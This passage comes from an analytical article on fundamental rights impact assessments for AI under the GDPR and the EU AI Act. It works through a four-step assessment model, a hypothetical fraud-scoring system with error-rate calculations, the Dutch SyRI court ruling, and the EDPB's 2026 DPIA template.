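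Another difficulty is that the organisation assesses its own system. The instruction to justify "why" the risks are proportionate, rather than examine whether they are, seems to assume that a justification exists. A university that has already paid for three years of exam software will find it easy to write one. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written for deployers by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that an assessment must "inform deployment decisions, not merely justify them after the fact". For the four-step model, this means completing step 3 before signing the contract and, ideally, giving the final say to someone who did not propose the system.

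### When the justification fails

Janssen and colleagues define step 3 without a rule for systems that fail it. But an interference that fails the proportionality test is unlawful, so the organisation may not simply move on to step 4 and add safeguards. What it should do instead depends on which Article 52(1) condition the system failed.

| Failed condition | Can mitigation help? | What the organisation should do |
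|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | No | Stop unless the law changes |
| Essence of the right | Only if a redesign leaves the core of the right intact | Stop, or start again from step 1 with a different system |
| Legitimate aim | No | Stop, since safeguards cannot improve the aim |
| Suitability | Sometimes, if the system can be made to work | Improve and test it before any use on real people |
| Necessity | Only by making the system itself less intrusive | Use the less intrusive alternative |
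| Balance | Often | Go on to step 4, then weigh again |

An organisation that fails on aim or necessity may be tempted to rewrite the purpose in step 1 until the system passes. Sometimes that is legitimate because the original purpose was vague. But if the university changes its purpose from "preventing cheating" to "preventing cheating without using exam halls", it should have to explain what is wrong with exam halls. Keeping earlier versions of the assessment would help a supervisor notice such changes.

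The Council of Europe draft's rule against unmitigated high risks is simpler than the proportionality test, but it would allow some systems that fail that test. Suppose the exam software recorded only how fast students type, the intrusion was minor, and typing speed had nothing to do with cheating. The risk might be low, so the draft's rule would allow the software, but it would fail the proportionality test because a useless measure cannot justify even a small interference. However, the draft's rule is firmer about unmitigated high risks, because an organisation cannot justify them by pointing to a very important aim, as it could try to do under the proportionality test.

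### Step 4: mitigation

In step 4, the organisation adopts technical or organisational measures, or both, to reduce the risks it has identified. For the exam software, a technical measure might be blurring everything in the picture except the student. An organisational measure might be a rule that no student fails because of a flag unless an examiner has watched the recording and heard the student's explanation.

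Each measure should address a specific risk from step 2, and someone must be able to carry it out. The division of responsibilities from step 1 helps identify who that is. The university can change its own exam rules, but only the supplier can blur the background. If the supplier refuses, the university has to treat the risk that blurring was meant to address as unmitigated.

In Janssen's 2020 approach, the risk level indicates the type of measure, so a more serious risk would call for stronger measures. ICTRecht's template is more detailed. For each risk, the user describes the preventive measures, names the person responsible, scores the residual risk, explains why the organisation accepts it, and sets out what will happen if the harm occurs anyway. The user scores the residual risk on the same grid as the original risk, so a reader can see how much the organisation expects the measures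 to reduce it.

This record is weakest where the organisation accepts residual risk. ICTRecht's template has a space for explaining the acceptance, but it sets no level above which the organisation must refuse the risk. Someone could accept a "very high" residual risk in a single sentence and still complete the form. The four-step model would offer better protection if the organisation had to check at this point whether its justification still holds.

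Measures can themselves interfere with rights. To find out whether the face comparison fails more often for students with dark skin, the university may need data on skin colour or ethnic origin, which are among the most sensitive data it could hold. If examiners review every flag, more people will watch recordings made in students' bedrooms. The university need not drop either measure for this reason, but it has to assess the new data collection and the additional viewers in steps 2 and 3, like any other interference.

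### Does the justification come too early?

The order of steps 3 and 4 is open to objection, because an organisation cannot complete the final weighing until it has chosen its safeguards, which affect how serious the interference is.

The exam software shows how the order of the steps can change the result. If the university first plans to keep all recordings indefinitely and fail flagged students automatically, the plan would almost certainly be disproportionate to the aim of preventing cheating. If it instead deletes unflagged recordings after a few days and lets examiners decide who fails, the plan may well be proportionate. A university that treated its first answer as final would reject a use that it could have made acceptable. If it assumed good safeguards in step 3, it might approve the system because of measures that it later finds too expensive.

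ICTRecht's template avoids this by reversing the order. The user identifies a risk, chooses measures, scores the remaining risk and only then decides whether to accept it. This order is more logical for the final decision, but by the time the university has negotiated with the supplier, trained its examiners and written a deletion policy, it will be reluctant to conclude that an exam hall would have worked just as well.

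There are therefore good reasons to consider necessity early. The European Commission's *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025), written for the Commission's own impact assessments of new policies, puts the search for less intrusive alternatives in the initial screening. It advises officials to look for limitations of rights ideally before they start any consultation. ICTRecht does something similar on a small scale. Its section on purpose, which comes before any discussion of risk, includes a question about why using the system is necessary and whether it is the best way to achieve the goal.

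Both sides of the argument are right about different parts of the proportionality test. The aim must be legitimate whatever the safeguards, and the organisation can usually judge suitability and necessity from a reasonably clear plan. Only the final balance has to wait, although safeguards occasionally affect necessity too, when they turn the system into its own less intrusive alternative. The most workable version of the model would run as follows:

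1. Complete steps 1 and 2.
2. In step 3, examine the aim, suitability and necessity, and stop if the system clearly fails.
3. Weigh the interference provisionally, to find out how much the safeguards need to achieve.
4. Choose the measures in step 4 and reassess the risks, including any that the measures create.
5. Repeat the weighing with the residual risk, and decide whether to use the system.

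This version is probably close to the thinking behind the original order. In Janssen's 2020 approach, balancing helps to determine the risk level, which then indicates the type of measures. Balancing comes first so that an organisation knows how much protection it owes people before it chooses the measures. But the result is provisional, so the organisation cannot also treat it as permission to use the system.

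The steps should also repeat over time, although Janssen and colleagues define them as a single sequence from purpose to mitigation. The Council of Europe draft stresses that human rights due diligence, the wider practice from which these assessments come, is a continuing process. For example, an update from the supplier could change the software's error rate, in which case the university could start again at step 2. Using the software for entrance exams would change both the purpose and the people affected, so the university would have to go back to step 1.

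### What the authors want from regulators

Janssen and colleagues also indicate how regulators might support organisations with practical guidance, because they trace the neglect of other rights partly to the guidance organisations had.

Regulators could probably help most with step 3. An organisation sees only its own system and has an interest in the result, whereas a supervisory authority can compare the arguments many organisations have made for similar systems. It could publish examples of justifications it found convincing and, perhaps more usefully, some it rejected. For step 2, it could list the rights typically at stake in a sector, so that a university would start from education and non-discrimination instead of the whole Charter. The risk is that organisations would not look for rights beyond those listed.

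Organisations still seemed to need this help three years after the 2022 article. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) includes an opinion on guiding providers and deployers to use FRIAs. The official forms for DPIAs and Article 27 FRIAs followed in 2026, both initially as drafts.

### What the AI Act changed

The model started from the GDPR. Organisations carried out the four steps because they had to do a DPIA and wanted it to cover fundamental rights properly. The AI Act created a separate duty to carry out a FRIA, which does not depend on personal data. This extends the model's reach only slightly, because most uses listed in Annex III involve evaluating or identifying people and so require personal data anyway. Rintamäki and Pandit (2024) found that the two laws overlap widely and argue for exploring how DPIAs and FRIAs could support each other, since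 both require assessing risks to rights and freedoms. The four steps therefore remain relevant under the AI Act.

The Act also settles part of step 1 by assigning to the provider or the deployer many of the responsibilities that Janssen and colleagues leave the organisation to define. For example, the university no longer has to negotiate over who writes the instructions for use. It still has to agree with the supplier on matters such as how quickly the supplier will correct a fault.

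Step 2 needs the biggest adjustment. It focuses on risks from a system's development, which suits an organisation that builds its own system or can inspect it. But the Act requires the deployer to carry out the FRIA, and the deployer has often bought a finished product and knows little about its development beyond what the provider discloses. In step 2, a university that buys exam software would have to rely on the provider's information and concentrate on how the software will affect its own staff and students. A university that develops and uses its own software is both provider and deployer, and could follow the 2022 wording much more closely.

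In the four-step model, it makes little difference whether the exam software counts as AI, because the organisation describes the software's tasks and assesses their effects. Under the Act, however, this classification decides whether the university has a duty. In its 2025 report, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights therefore calls for a broad interpretation of "AI system". It also wants to avoid loopholes in the "filter", the rule that lets a provider conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk.

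The deployer can no longer choose its own format. A public university, for example, can still carry out the four steps first and then transfer the results to the official template, but it would have to keep its step 3 reasoning in the DPIA or attach it separately.

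## What do the four steps look like when applied to one system?

Suppose a city pays benefits to 100,000 people and wants an AI system to score their files for possible fraud. These figures are invented, and real ones are scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that there is still little evidence on how AI systems behave once public bodies use them.

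In this city, 2% of recipients, or 2,000 people, commit fraud. The system scores each file, and an investigator looks into every file that scores above a threshold. The system flags 80% of those who commit fraud (its detection rate) and 5% of the 98,000 honest recipients (its false-positive rate).

### Step 1: purpose

The city writes that its purpose is to find and recover benefits that people obtained by fraud. The system's task is to pick out files for investigation.

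Someone who reports a pay rise a month late out of confusion has been overpaid but hasn't committed fraud. If the supplier trained the system on all past overpayments, it will also flag people who find the forms difficult, and the city would have to change either the system or its stated purpose.

The city also has to decide who sets the threshold. The supplier may deliver the system with a default, but the threshold determines how many honest people the city will investigate. That is a policy decision, so someone at the city should make it and sign for it.

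### Step 2: risks

The system flags 1,600 people who committed fraud (80% of 2,000) and 4,900 who did not (5% of 98,000). Only about 25% of these 6,500 flags are right, because honest recipients vastly outnumber the others. An official who hears "5% false positives" could easily assume that 95% are right. The result also depends heavily on the 2% fraud rate, which the city can only estimate. If 1% of recipients commit fraud, the same system flags 5,750 people and is right about 14% of them.

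The false-positive rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 20,000 recipients belong to an ethnic minority in which fraud is no more common than elsewhere, but the false-positive rate is 10%. The system then wrongly flags 1,960 of the 19,600 honest people in the minority. The other 2,940 errors fall on 78,400 honest people, a rate of 3.75%. People in the minority therefore account for two fifths of the errors, although they are only a fifth of the recipients. Their higher rate could arise simply because registers spell foreign names in different ways, so that records fail to match.

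The flags are also less reliable for minority recipients. If the system detects 80% of the fraud in both groups, 30% of the majority recipients it flags have committed fraud, compared with 14% of the minority recipients it flags. An investigator who gives every flag the same weight will overestimate the evidence against minority recipients.

The city has to describe what happens after a flag before it can judge severity, because these figures don't measure how much a wrong flag harms the person. If the investigator only asks for three bank statements, 4,900 honest people each lose an afternoon, but some of them will be unable to pay the rent if the city stops their payments until the investigation ends.

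### Step 3: justification

This example assumes that a law allows the city to combine the records the system needs. Protecting public money from fraud is a legitimate aim, and the system is suitable for it because one in four of the files it flags contains fraud, compared with one in fifty of all files.

To assess necessity, the city has to compare the system with less intrusive methods. The most obvious is to check 6,500 files at random, without scoring anyone. At a fraud rate of 2%, those checks would find about 130 cases, compared with the system's 1,600. Investigators would have to check 80,000 files at random to find 1,600 cases. If these estimates are sound, random checks are not an equally effective alternative.

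Comparing the system with random checks doesn't settle necessity as a whole, because random checks are a weak alternative. The city should also test whether a simple comparison of declared income with tax records would find nearly as much fraud using far less data, or whether better checks on new applications would prevent most of the fraud.

The random checks are still useful for the final balance because they show who gains from the scoring. Checking 6,500 random files would mean investigating 6,370 honest people. Scoring reduces that to 4,900, but only honest people in the majority benefit. The number of them investigated falls from 5,096 to 2,940, while the number of honest people investigated in the minority rises from about 1,274 to 1,960.

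The city must judge whether detecting 1,600 cases justifies this. Knowing the amount of money recovered would help, but no formula can weigh euros against wrongful suspicion. The unequal error rates need a separate justification, and good average performance is a weak one to offer the people for whom the system works badly. On these figures, the city would have difficulty defending the system as planned, so it should treat the result as provisional and see what mitigation can achieve.

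### Step 4: mitigation

The simplest measure is to raise the threshold. Suppose this lowers the detection rate to 60% and the false-positive rate to 1.5%. The system now flags 2,670 people, of whom 1,200 committed fraud.

| | Random checks | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 6,500 | 6,500 | 2,670 |
| Fraud cases found | 130 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Fraud cases missed | 1,870 | 400 | 800 |
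| Honest people investigated | 6,370 | 4,900 | 1,470 |
| Share of investigations that find fraud | 2% | 25% | 45% |

The change spares 3,430 honest people an investigation and lets 400 more cases of fraud go undetected. With the lower threshold, the city would investigate between eight and nine more honest people for each extra case it found. These figures make the trade-off unusually clear, but reasonable people could still disagree about which threshold to choose.

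The necessity test does not require the city to raise the threshold, because the higher threshold finds less fraud and so isn't equally effective. That changes if the city has only enough investigators for about 2,700 files. If they picked that many at random from the 6,500 flags, they would find some 660 cases, whereas the higher threshold would give them 1,200. The lower threshold would then put thousands more people under suspicion without helping the city find more fraud. The result of the necessity test could therefore depend on staffing, which is easy to leave out of a rights assessment.

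A higher threshold does not necessarily reduce the unequal treatment. If the minority still bears two fifths of the errors, the system wrongly flags 588 of its members, a rate of 3%, against about 1.1% for everyone else. Far fewer people are wrongly flagged, but the ratio between the two rates is the same as before. The ratio could also have improved or worsened, and the city could not tell which from the overall rate of 1.5%. It has to measure the errors for each group again and, if the gap remains, find and remove the cause, such as the mismatched names.

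Other measures reduce the harm of each error. The city could keep paying benefits during an investigation, tell people why the system flagged them, and have an official look at the file before anyone contacts the recipient. It could also keep a small number of random checks, since otherwise it learns about fraud only among people the system has flagged. A random sample of 1,000 files would include about 20 cases of fraud if the 2% rate is right, which is enough to rule out a rate of 5% but not one of 1.5%.

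With these measures in place, the city returns to step 3. Its case is now much stronger, especially if it has closed the gap between the groups. If it hasn't, it would have to explain why it wants to start before fixing the system.

### What a narrow DPIA could miss

The city also needs a DPIA. A narrow one, based on a literal reading of "data protection", would mainly examine what data the system uses, how secure they are and how long the city keeps them. The table lists predictions of how such a DPIA would deal with the findings. The Charter articles follow ICTRecht's list.

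| Finding | Would a narrow DPIA record it? | Charter right |
|---|---|---|
| The city combines data on 100,000 people, nearly all of them honest | Probably | Private life and data protection (Articles 7 and 8) |
| Too many employees can see who has a flag | Probably | Data protection (Article 8) |
| The system wrongly flags 4,900 people | Probably, as a problem of accuracy | Data protection (Article 8) |
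| A wrong flag delays or stops a benefit | It could miss this | Access to social security (Article 34) |
| The minority's false-positive rate is 10%, against 3.75% for others | It could miss this | Equal treatment (Articles 20 and 21) |
| People cannot find out why they have a flag, so they cannot contest it | Only in part, as a gap in the privacy notice | Effective remedy and reasons (Article 47) |
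| Investigators treat a flag as proof | It could miss this | Presumption of innocence (Article 48) |

A narrow DPIA could record the 4,900 errors as a percentage under "data quality" without mentioning what they mean for anyone's rent. The GDPR expects more, but practice may well fall short. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a summary by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes DPIAs as often minimal, with no publication or public participation.

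### What SyRI did

The Netherlands had a real system of this kind, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which linked the records of several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. In February 2020, in a case brought by civil society organisations, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

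Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and other bodies could set up a joint project, usually for one neighbourhood. The law let them use 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions and benefits. A processing agency replaced names with codes and ran the records against a "risk model". A file received points for each indicator it matched, with more points for rarer indicators, and files above a cut-off counted as potential hits. One published example of a possible sign of fraud was two people who had registered at different addresses but lived together.

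The agency then restored the names behind the hits and sent the files to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who chose whom to report. The participating bodies received the resulting "risk reports", which could stay in a register for up to two years. Nobody had to tell the people concerned, but they could ask whether the register contained a report about them.

*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the government did not disclose the actual risk model, the algorithm that applied it, or the analysts' method. The government withheld these details even from parliament because it feared that fraudsters would adapt. In court, the State described the system as a simple decision tree but gave the judges no way to check this.

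### Why the court ruled against it

The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from EU law, but interpreted it using the data protection principles in the Charter and the GDPR. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the dispute was about whether that interference was justified.

The court accepted much of the State's justification. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that there was a "pressing social need" for legislation of this kind. The claimants did not contest the State's estimate that welfare fraud amounted to between half a billion and one billion euros. They argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court held that the State did not have to prove the system's effectiveness in advance. They also proposed stricter checks on applications as an alternative, but the court found they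 had not shown that such checks would be enough.

On these points the court was more lenient than a good step 3 would be. It left the national authorities some room for judgement, whereas a city assessing its own system can find out whether that system works. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that SyRI apparently never had much success in uncovering fraud.

The legislation failed because it did not strike a fair balance between its aim and the intrusion into private life. The court mainly objected that nobody could verify how SyRI selected people. Without knowing the indicators or how the inspectorate had validated them, the court could not conclude that the interference was always proportionate, and found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report.

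The State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court did not consider that unlawful in itself, but saw a risk that the system would make biased connections based on, for example, low socio-economic status or an immigration background. Because of the secrecy around SyRI, the court also could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk. CECU asserts in its summary that SyRI used ethnic proxies and disproportionately targeted migrants, but the court made no such finding.

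The court also objected to the amount of data involved, as it could hardly think of any personal data that SyRI could not use. Each participating body judged whether its own data were necessary, but no independent party reviewed the whole project before it began. The court did not accept these separate judgements as a substitute for a comprehensive review. The city in the example would repeat the mistake if it asked each department to approve its own dataset but never assessed the combined data.

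The judges reached this result without figures like the 4,900 wrong flags or the minority's 1,960. They also used the right to private life to address discrimination and people's ability to defend themselves, so an assessment that starts from privacy does not have to be narrow.

### What the judgment said about DPIAs

The State had not carried out a DPIA for the individual SyRI projects. It argued that it had done one for the legislation as a whole, which the GDPR allows in place of separate assessments in some cases. The court was not persuaded, because the general assessment dated from before the GDPR applied and the court could not tell whether it met the GDPR's requirements. The State also had not explained why it did not assess each project, given how serious the intrusion was and that there had apparently been only five projects since the legislation took effect.

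The court treated the missing DPIAs as part of its wider concern about safeguards and did not rule that the State broke Article 35. It expressly left open whether SyRI breached specific provisions of the GDPR or the Convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. The judgment therefore supports assessing each use of a system separately, but it does not establish what a DPIA must contain.

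The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. The court had removed the binding effect of the SyRI provisions for the successful claimants and the people they represented, but public bodies kept their general power to exchange data to combat fraud. The court also refused to order the State to disclose the risk models or destroy the data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the judgment's direct legal effects limited and think a court might approve a similar system if the government were more open about it. That seems plausible, but openness alone would not resolve the court's objection that no independent party had reviewed the projects beforehand.

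## Which parts of the four-step model come from the DPIA?

Every step of the four-step model has a counterpart in the DPIA. Janssen and colleagues changed the order, so that an organisation assesses the risks before it justifies them. They also changed what the organisation has to justify, from the processing of personal data to possible infringements of any fundamental right.

### The four required contents of a DPIA

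Article 35(7) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the GDPR, sets a minimum. A DPIA must contain:

- (a) a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes, including, where applicable, the legitimate interest that the controller pursues;
- (b) an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate in relation to those purposes;
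- (c) an assessment of the risks that the processing poses to data subjects' rights and freedoms (data subjects are the people whose data the controller processes);
- (d) the measures planned to address those risks, including safeguards, security measures and ways to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR.

"Legitimate interest" in (a) is one of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing personal data. It lets a company process data for its own purposes unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override them. This may be why Janssen's 2020 approach weighed risks to rights against the controller's interests.

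### How the elements match

The table sets these contents beside the four steps and the six elements of Article 27(1) of the AI Act.

| Matter | DPIA, Article 35(7) | Four-step model | Article 27 FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and use | (a) | Step 1 | (a) |
| Division of responsibilities | Not required | Step 1 | Only for oversight and governance, (e) and (f) |
| Period and frequency | Not separately required | Not separately required | (b) |
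| People affected | Data subjects only, under (c) | Not separately required | (c) |
| Risks | (c) | Step 2 | (d) |
| Necessity and proportionality | (b), for the processing | Step 3, for infringements of rights | Not required |
| Measures to reduce risks | (d) | Step 4 | Only human oversight, (e) |
| Response if harm occurs | Not separately required | Not separately required | (f) |

The DPIA and step 1 match closely on purpose, but they describe slightly different things. For the city that scores benefit files for possible fraud, the DPIA would describe how tax and benefit records reach the scoring system and when the city deletes them. Under step 1, the city would write that the system picks out files for investigation. It would also have to describe what an investigator does with a flagged file, because Article 27(1)(a) concerns the city's own procedures. A city that copied the description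 from its DPIA could easily leave out the investigator's role.

Article 35(7) does not mention responsibilities, because other GDPR articles assign them to controllers and processors (companies that handle data on a controller's behalf). A supplier that sells the city its scoring software but never handles the city's data is neither a controller nor a processor, even though it knows best how the system was trained. Step 1 also covers the supplier, so it is more useful than the DPIA for software that an organisation buys.

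One weakness of the DPIA is that it treats affected people inconsistently. Under (c), the controller assesses risks to data subjects, so the wording does not cover a claimant's partner who does not appear in the file. Under (d), however, the measures must take into account the rights of data subjects "and other persons concerned". Read literally, these provisions require the city to consider the partner's rights when choosing measures, without having assessed the risks to the partner. Article 27(1)(c) covers everyone the system is likely to affect, and the four-step model starts from rights, regardless of who holds them.

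The two risk assessments are similar in scope because the GDPR's "rights and freedoms" extend beyond data protection. Article 35(7) does not list the period and frequency of use, but the controller can include them in its description of the processing.

Step 4 and (d) mostly overlap too, but the measures in (d) are also meant to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR. A register of completed privacy training, for example, would help demonstrate compliance without reducing any particular risk from step 2. Complaint procedures and plans for correcting harm could fit under (d) or step 4, but Article 27(1)(f) of the AI Act makes them compulsory.

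### Necessity before or after risk

Article 35(7) of the GDPR lists necessity and proportionality before risk, whereas the four-step model puts justification after risk. A controller that follows the GDPR's list in order will therefore judge proportionality before it has assessed the risks, but the article doesn't require that order. For example, the combined *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, places "Risks to people" directly before the necessity and proportionality of the processing.

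This could change the result for the city. When it reaches (b), it knows which records it wants to combine and why, but it doesn't yet know that the system wrongly flags 10% of honest recipients in the ethnic minority, against 3.75% of other honest recipients. It would therefore weigh the recovery of public money against a data-matching exercise, and would probably approve the plan. It would discover the error rates under (c) and then look for a measure to address them under (d). If that measure only halved the gap, the list includes no obvious point at which to reconsider whether to score people at all. In the four-step order, the city already knows the error rates when it has to justify the system.

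The GDPR's order is better at stopping unnecessary projects early. If a simple comparison of declared income with tax records finds as much fraud as the scoring system, the city can drop the system without paying anyone to measure its error rates. Under the four-step order, the city would assess the system's risks before finding out that it doesn't need the system.

An early necessity test only works for fairly obvious alternatives, though. To decide which of two effective methods is less intrusive, the city has to know how each would affect people, and working that out is part of the risk assessment.

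### What has to be proportionate

Article 35(7)(b) requires the controller to assess the processing "in relation to the purposes". On a narrow reading, this means checking whether the purpose requires each use of data. The city would consider whether it needs ten years of tax records or only two, and how many employees need access to the scores. The proportionality test for an interference with a right is broader because it also covers the importance of the purpose and all of the measure's effects on the right, including any that the use of data does not cause.

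A system can pass the narrow check but fail the broader test. Suppose the city uses only income and address data, gives three investigators access and deletes the scores after a month. Few data protection officers would object to the amount of data. But if the city stops payments to everyone the system flags, thousands of honest people lose their income, and using less data would not make that easier to justify.

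The two standards can conflict. If the city stops using employment records, its processing becomes less intrusive, but the system may confuse more people who have similar incomes for different reasons, and so wrongly flag more of them. A controller that considers only the processing would count this change as an improvement.

They overlap because processing personal data itself interferes with the right to data protection. Assessing the processing therefore covers that right, and often private life, but may not cover social security, equal treatment or a fair hearing. The GDPR does not require controllers to read (b) so narrowly, since the regulation protects fundamental rights in general. The EDPB's 2026 template encourages a broader reading, though not consistently.

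### The EDPB's 2026 template

The EDPB adopted version 1.0 of its template on 10 March 2026. It has seven sections, numbered from 0 to 6:

- Section 0 covers the parties, the launch and end dates, and the DPIA itself. The controller names the team, keeps a log of versions, and explains what it has left out of the assessment and why. The nine criteria from the 2017 guidelines appear as tick boxes for the reasons to carry out a DPIA.
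- Section 1 describes the data, the purposes, any reuse, and the path of the data from collection to deletion. It also covers the scale and frequency of the processing and any vulnerable groups.
- Section 2 deals with compliance. The controller gives a legal basis for each purpose, justifies each item of data and its retention period, and lists its measures. It marks each measure as planned, partially implemented or implemented.
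- Section 3 covers the effects of the planned processing on people's rights, followed by necessity and then proportionality.
- Section 4 covers risks from accidents, errors and abuse. The controller scores all the risks, including those from section 3, adds measures where necessary, and scores what remains.
- Section 5 records the advice of the data protection officer and the views of data subjects.
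- Section 6 contains the decision. The controller rejects the project, consults the authority, approves the project, or approves it on conditions.

According to the EDPB's accompanying guide, *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment Explainer* (2026), section 3 covers the harm that the processing can cause when it works as intended and nobody breaks the rules, while section 4 covers risks that arise when something departs from the plan. Such departures include software bugs, employees misusing their access, and outside attacks.

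This puts the template closer to the four-step model than to the order of Article 35(7). The controller identifies the harm that the design itself causes before weighing that harm against the benefits. The template also addresses part of the objection that the four-step model weighs a system before choosing its safeguards. The controller lists its planned measures in section 2 and then, in section 3, assesses the processing with those measures included.

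But the division between the two kinds of risk could leave serious harm out of the balancing. The city knows that its system will wrongly flag 5% of honest recipients, so those errors belong in section 3. It is less clear where the cause of the minority's higher error rate belongs. If records fail to match because registers spell foreign names differently, that could be "wrong design", which the explainer lists as a source of risk in section 3, or an operational error, which belongs in section 4. Under the explainer, controllers base the balancing on the results from section 3. A city that recorded the name problem in section 4 would still have to score it and could still reject the project over it, but might never weigh the unequal treatment against the money recovered.

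Controllers usually score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, using levels such as low, medium and high. They can then adjust the score, for instance by raising it if the people affected are patients, workers or migrants. A very severe risk may be unacceptable even if it is unlikely. The explainer uses "inherent risk" to mean the risk with the initially planned measures in place, but in risk management the term often means the risk before any measures. A controller that overlooks this difference could count the same safeguard twice, in the initial score and again in the residual risk.

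On necessity, the explainer requires controllers to show that the processing works and is the least intrusive option, with evidence on the alternatives they considered and how effective those would be. On proportionality, it first calls for weighing the advantages against the disadvantages for people's "fundamental rights and freedoms", but ends with a question about limitations to "data protection and privacy rights". It also counts benefits to the controller's organisation, while the form mentions only benefits to the data subject and collective benefits. A company could therefore cite the explainer to count its savings as a benefit, but a critic could object that the form does not include such benefits.

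The four-step model has no rule for a system that fails the justification. The explainer fills this gap by listing failure of any required test as a reason to abandon the processing. But neither document has the controller repeat the weighing in section 3 after adding measures in section 4.

The template is still a draft, and the EDPB does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Comments were due by 9 June 2026 (EDPB, 2026). After revising the template, the EDPB plans for every data protection authority to adopt it, either as its only template or as a "meta-template" that its national template must be compatible with.

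Some comments concerned the form's limits. The European Banking Federation (EBF) wanted more emphasis on how to assess necessity, proportionality and risk, and pointed out that a DPIA need not be a single document. Its members have an interest in keeping that flexibility, but their request for more on method is reasonable because the form provides one empty box for the whole proportionality assessment. CEDPO, a confederation of data protection officers' associations, wanted the introduction to state that a good DPIA needs people with different kinds of expertise, because it feared that some organisations would otherwise treat the exercise as a "documentation formality".

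### What changed from the 2017 guidelines

The template builds on guidelines written before the GDPR took effect. The Article 29 Working Party published a draft on 4 April 2017 and adopted the revised version on 4 October, according to Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*. The EDPB endorsed the guidelines on its first day, 25 May 2018.

An annex to the 2017 guidelines contains a checklist for an acceptable DPIA. Under necessity and proportionality, it lists points such as a specified purpose, a lawful basis, limited data and limited storage, along with measures that support data subjects' rights to information, access and correction. A controller could complete all of these without comparing its plan with an alternative. The three risk events on the checklist are illegitimate access to data, unwanted modification and disappearance. These are all failures of information security and don't include the harm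 that a secure, accurate database can cause.

The 2026 template moves most of the compliance points to section 2 and gives necessity and proportionality their own boxes. It keeps the three security events as a minimum for section 4, but adds the harm a system causes when it works as planned. The older checklist supports Janssen and colleagues' complaint that DPIA guidance neglected wider rights. The EDPB has since accepted much of the substance of this complaint, although its template has no list of rights to check.

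### Advice and the views of those affected

Under the GDPR, a controller that has a data protection officer must seek the officer's advice on the DPIA. The officer also monitors how the controller carries out the assessment. In section 5 of the template, the controller records the officer's advice and explains how it acted on the advice, which makes this harder to ignore. Neither the four steps nor Article 27 provides for a comparable adviser.

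A data protection officer may not be the right person to assess the effects on every fundamental right. In *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), an interview study of privacy professionals, one participant felt assessing fundamental rights could mean "invading some other team's scope". Eight of 16 participants nevertheless described combining DPIAs and FRIAs, and another warned against assuming the two are identical. An organisation that follows the four steps as part of its DPIA would probably need advice from outside its privacy team on matters such as discrimination or employment.

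The controller must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives only "where appropriate". The template makes this somewhat harder to skip, because a controller that doesn't involve them has to explain why doing so was inappropriate or impossible. The four-step model and Article 27 contain no equivalent.

### Consulting and notifying authorities

Article 36 of the GDPR sets out when the controller must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. *Article 36 Prior consultation* (2016) is confusingly worded because it makes the duty depend on how high the risk would be "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Read literally, this would require consultation for nearly every DPIA, since a high risk is usually why the controller had to carry one out.

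Authorities interpret the duty to consult more narrowly. The Greek authority, the HDPA, limits it to high risks that the controller cannot adequately mitigate, and requires requests to describe those residual risks and their possible consequences in detail. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* also refers to the high risks that remain after safeguards. This reading fits the rule's purpose better, because otherwise authorities would have to examine thousands of projects whose risks the controllers had already dealt with.

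The authority must give written advice if it believes the processing would infringe the GDPR, particularly because the controller has not sufficiently identified or mitigated the risk. It has eight weeks to do so, and can take another six for complex cases. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing. Member states may require controllers to consult the authority or get its prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including social protection and public health. In such a country, the city might have to consult the authority about its fraud system even if it considered the residual risk low.

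A useless system can fail the proportionality test even if its residual risk is too low to trigger consultation under Article 36, so consultation does not replace the test.

Under the AI Act, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of every Article 27 FRIA, whatever the residual risk, but need not wait for a reply. A city with a grave unresolved risk would therefore have to wait for the data protection authority under the GDPR, but not for the market surveillance authority.

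Routine notification is older than the DPIA. Rijo explains that the 1995 Data Protection Directive required organisations to notify regulators of most processing, and regulators to check risky processing in advance. The GDPR replaced this system with self-assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act brings back notification for some uses of AI, but without the advance checks.

### The proposal to change the DPIA rules

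On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed two regulations to simplify EU digital law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended Article 27, became law in July 2026. The other would amend the GDPR and other laws. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, found that the GDPR amendments were the most far-reaching part of the package and central to the dispute over whether it simplifies the rules or weakens them.

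The proposal would replace national authorities' DPIA lists with common EU lists of processing that does and does not require a DPIA, and would introduce a common template and methodology. The EDPB would draft these documents, and the Commission would review and adopt them through an implementing act, which sets binding rules for applying a law. The law firm Matheson's briefing, *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, advised controllers to compare their own forms with the EDPB's draft template because it might become mandatory.

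The amendments to the DPIA rules do not appear to have become law. In November 2026, Rijo still described a system of national lists with no prescribed format. The Commission's estimate of the savings assumed that the package would be adopted by early 2027.

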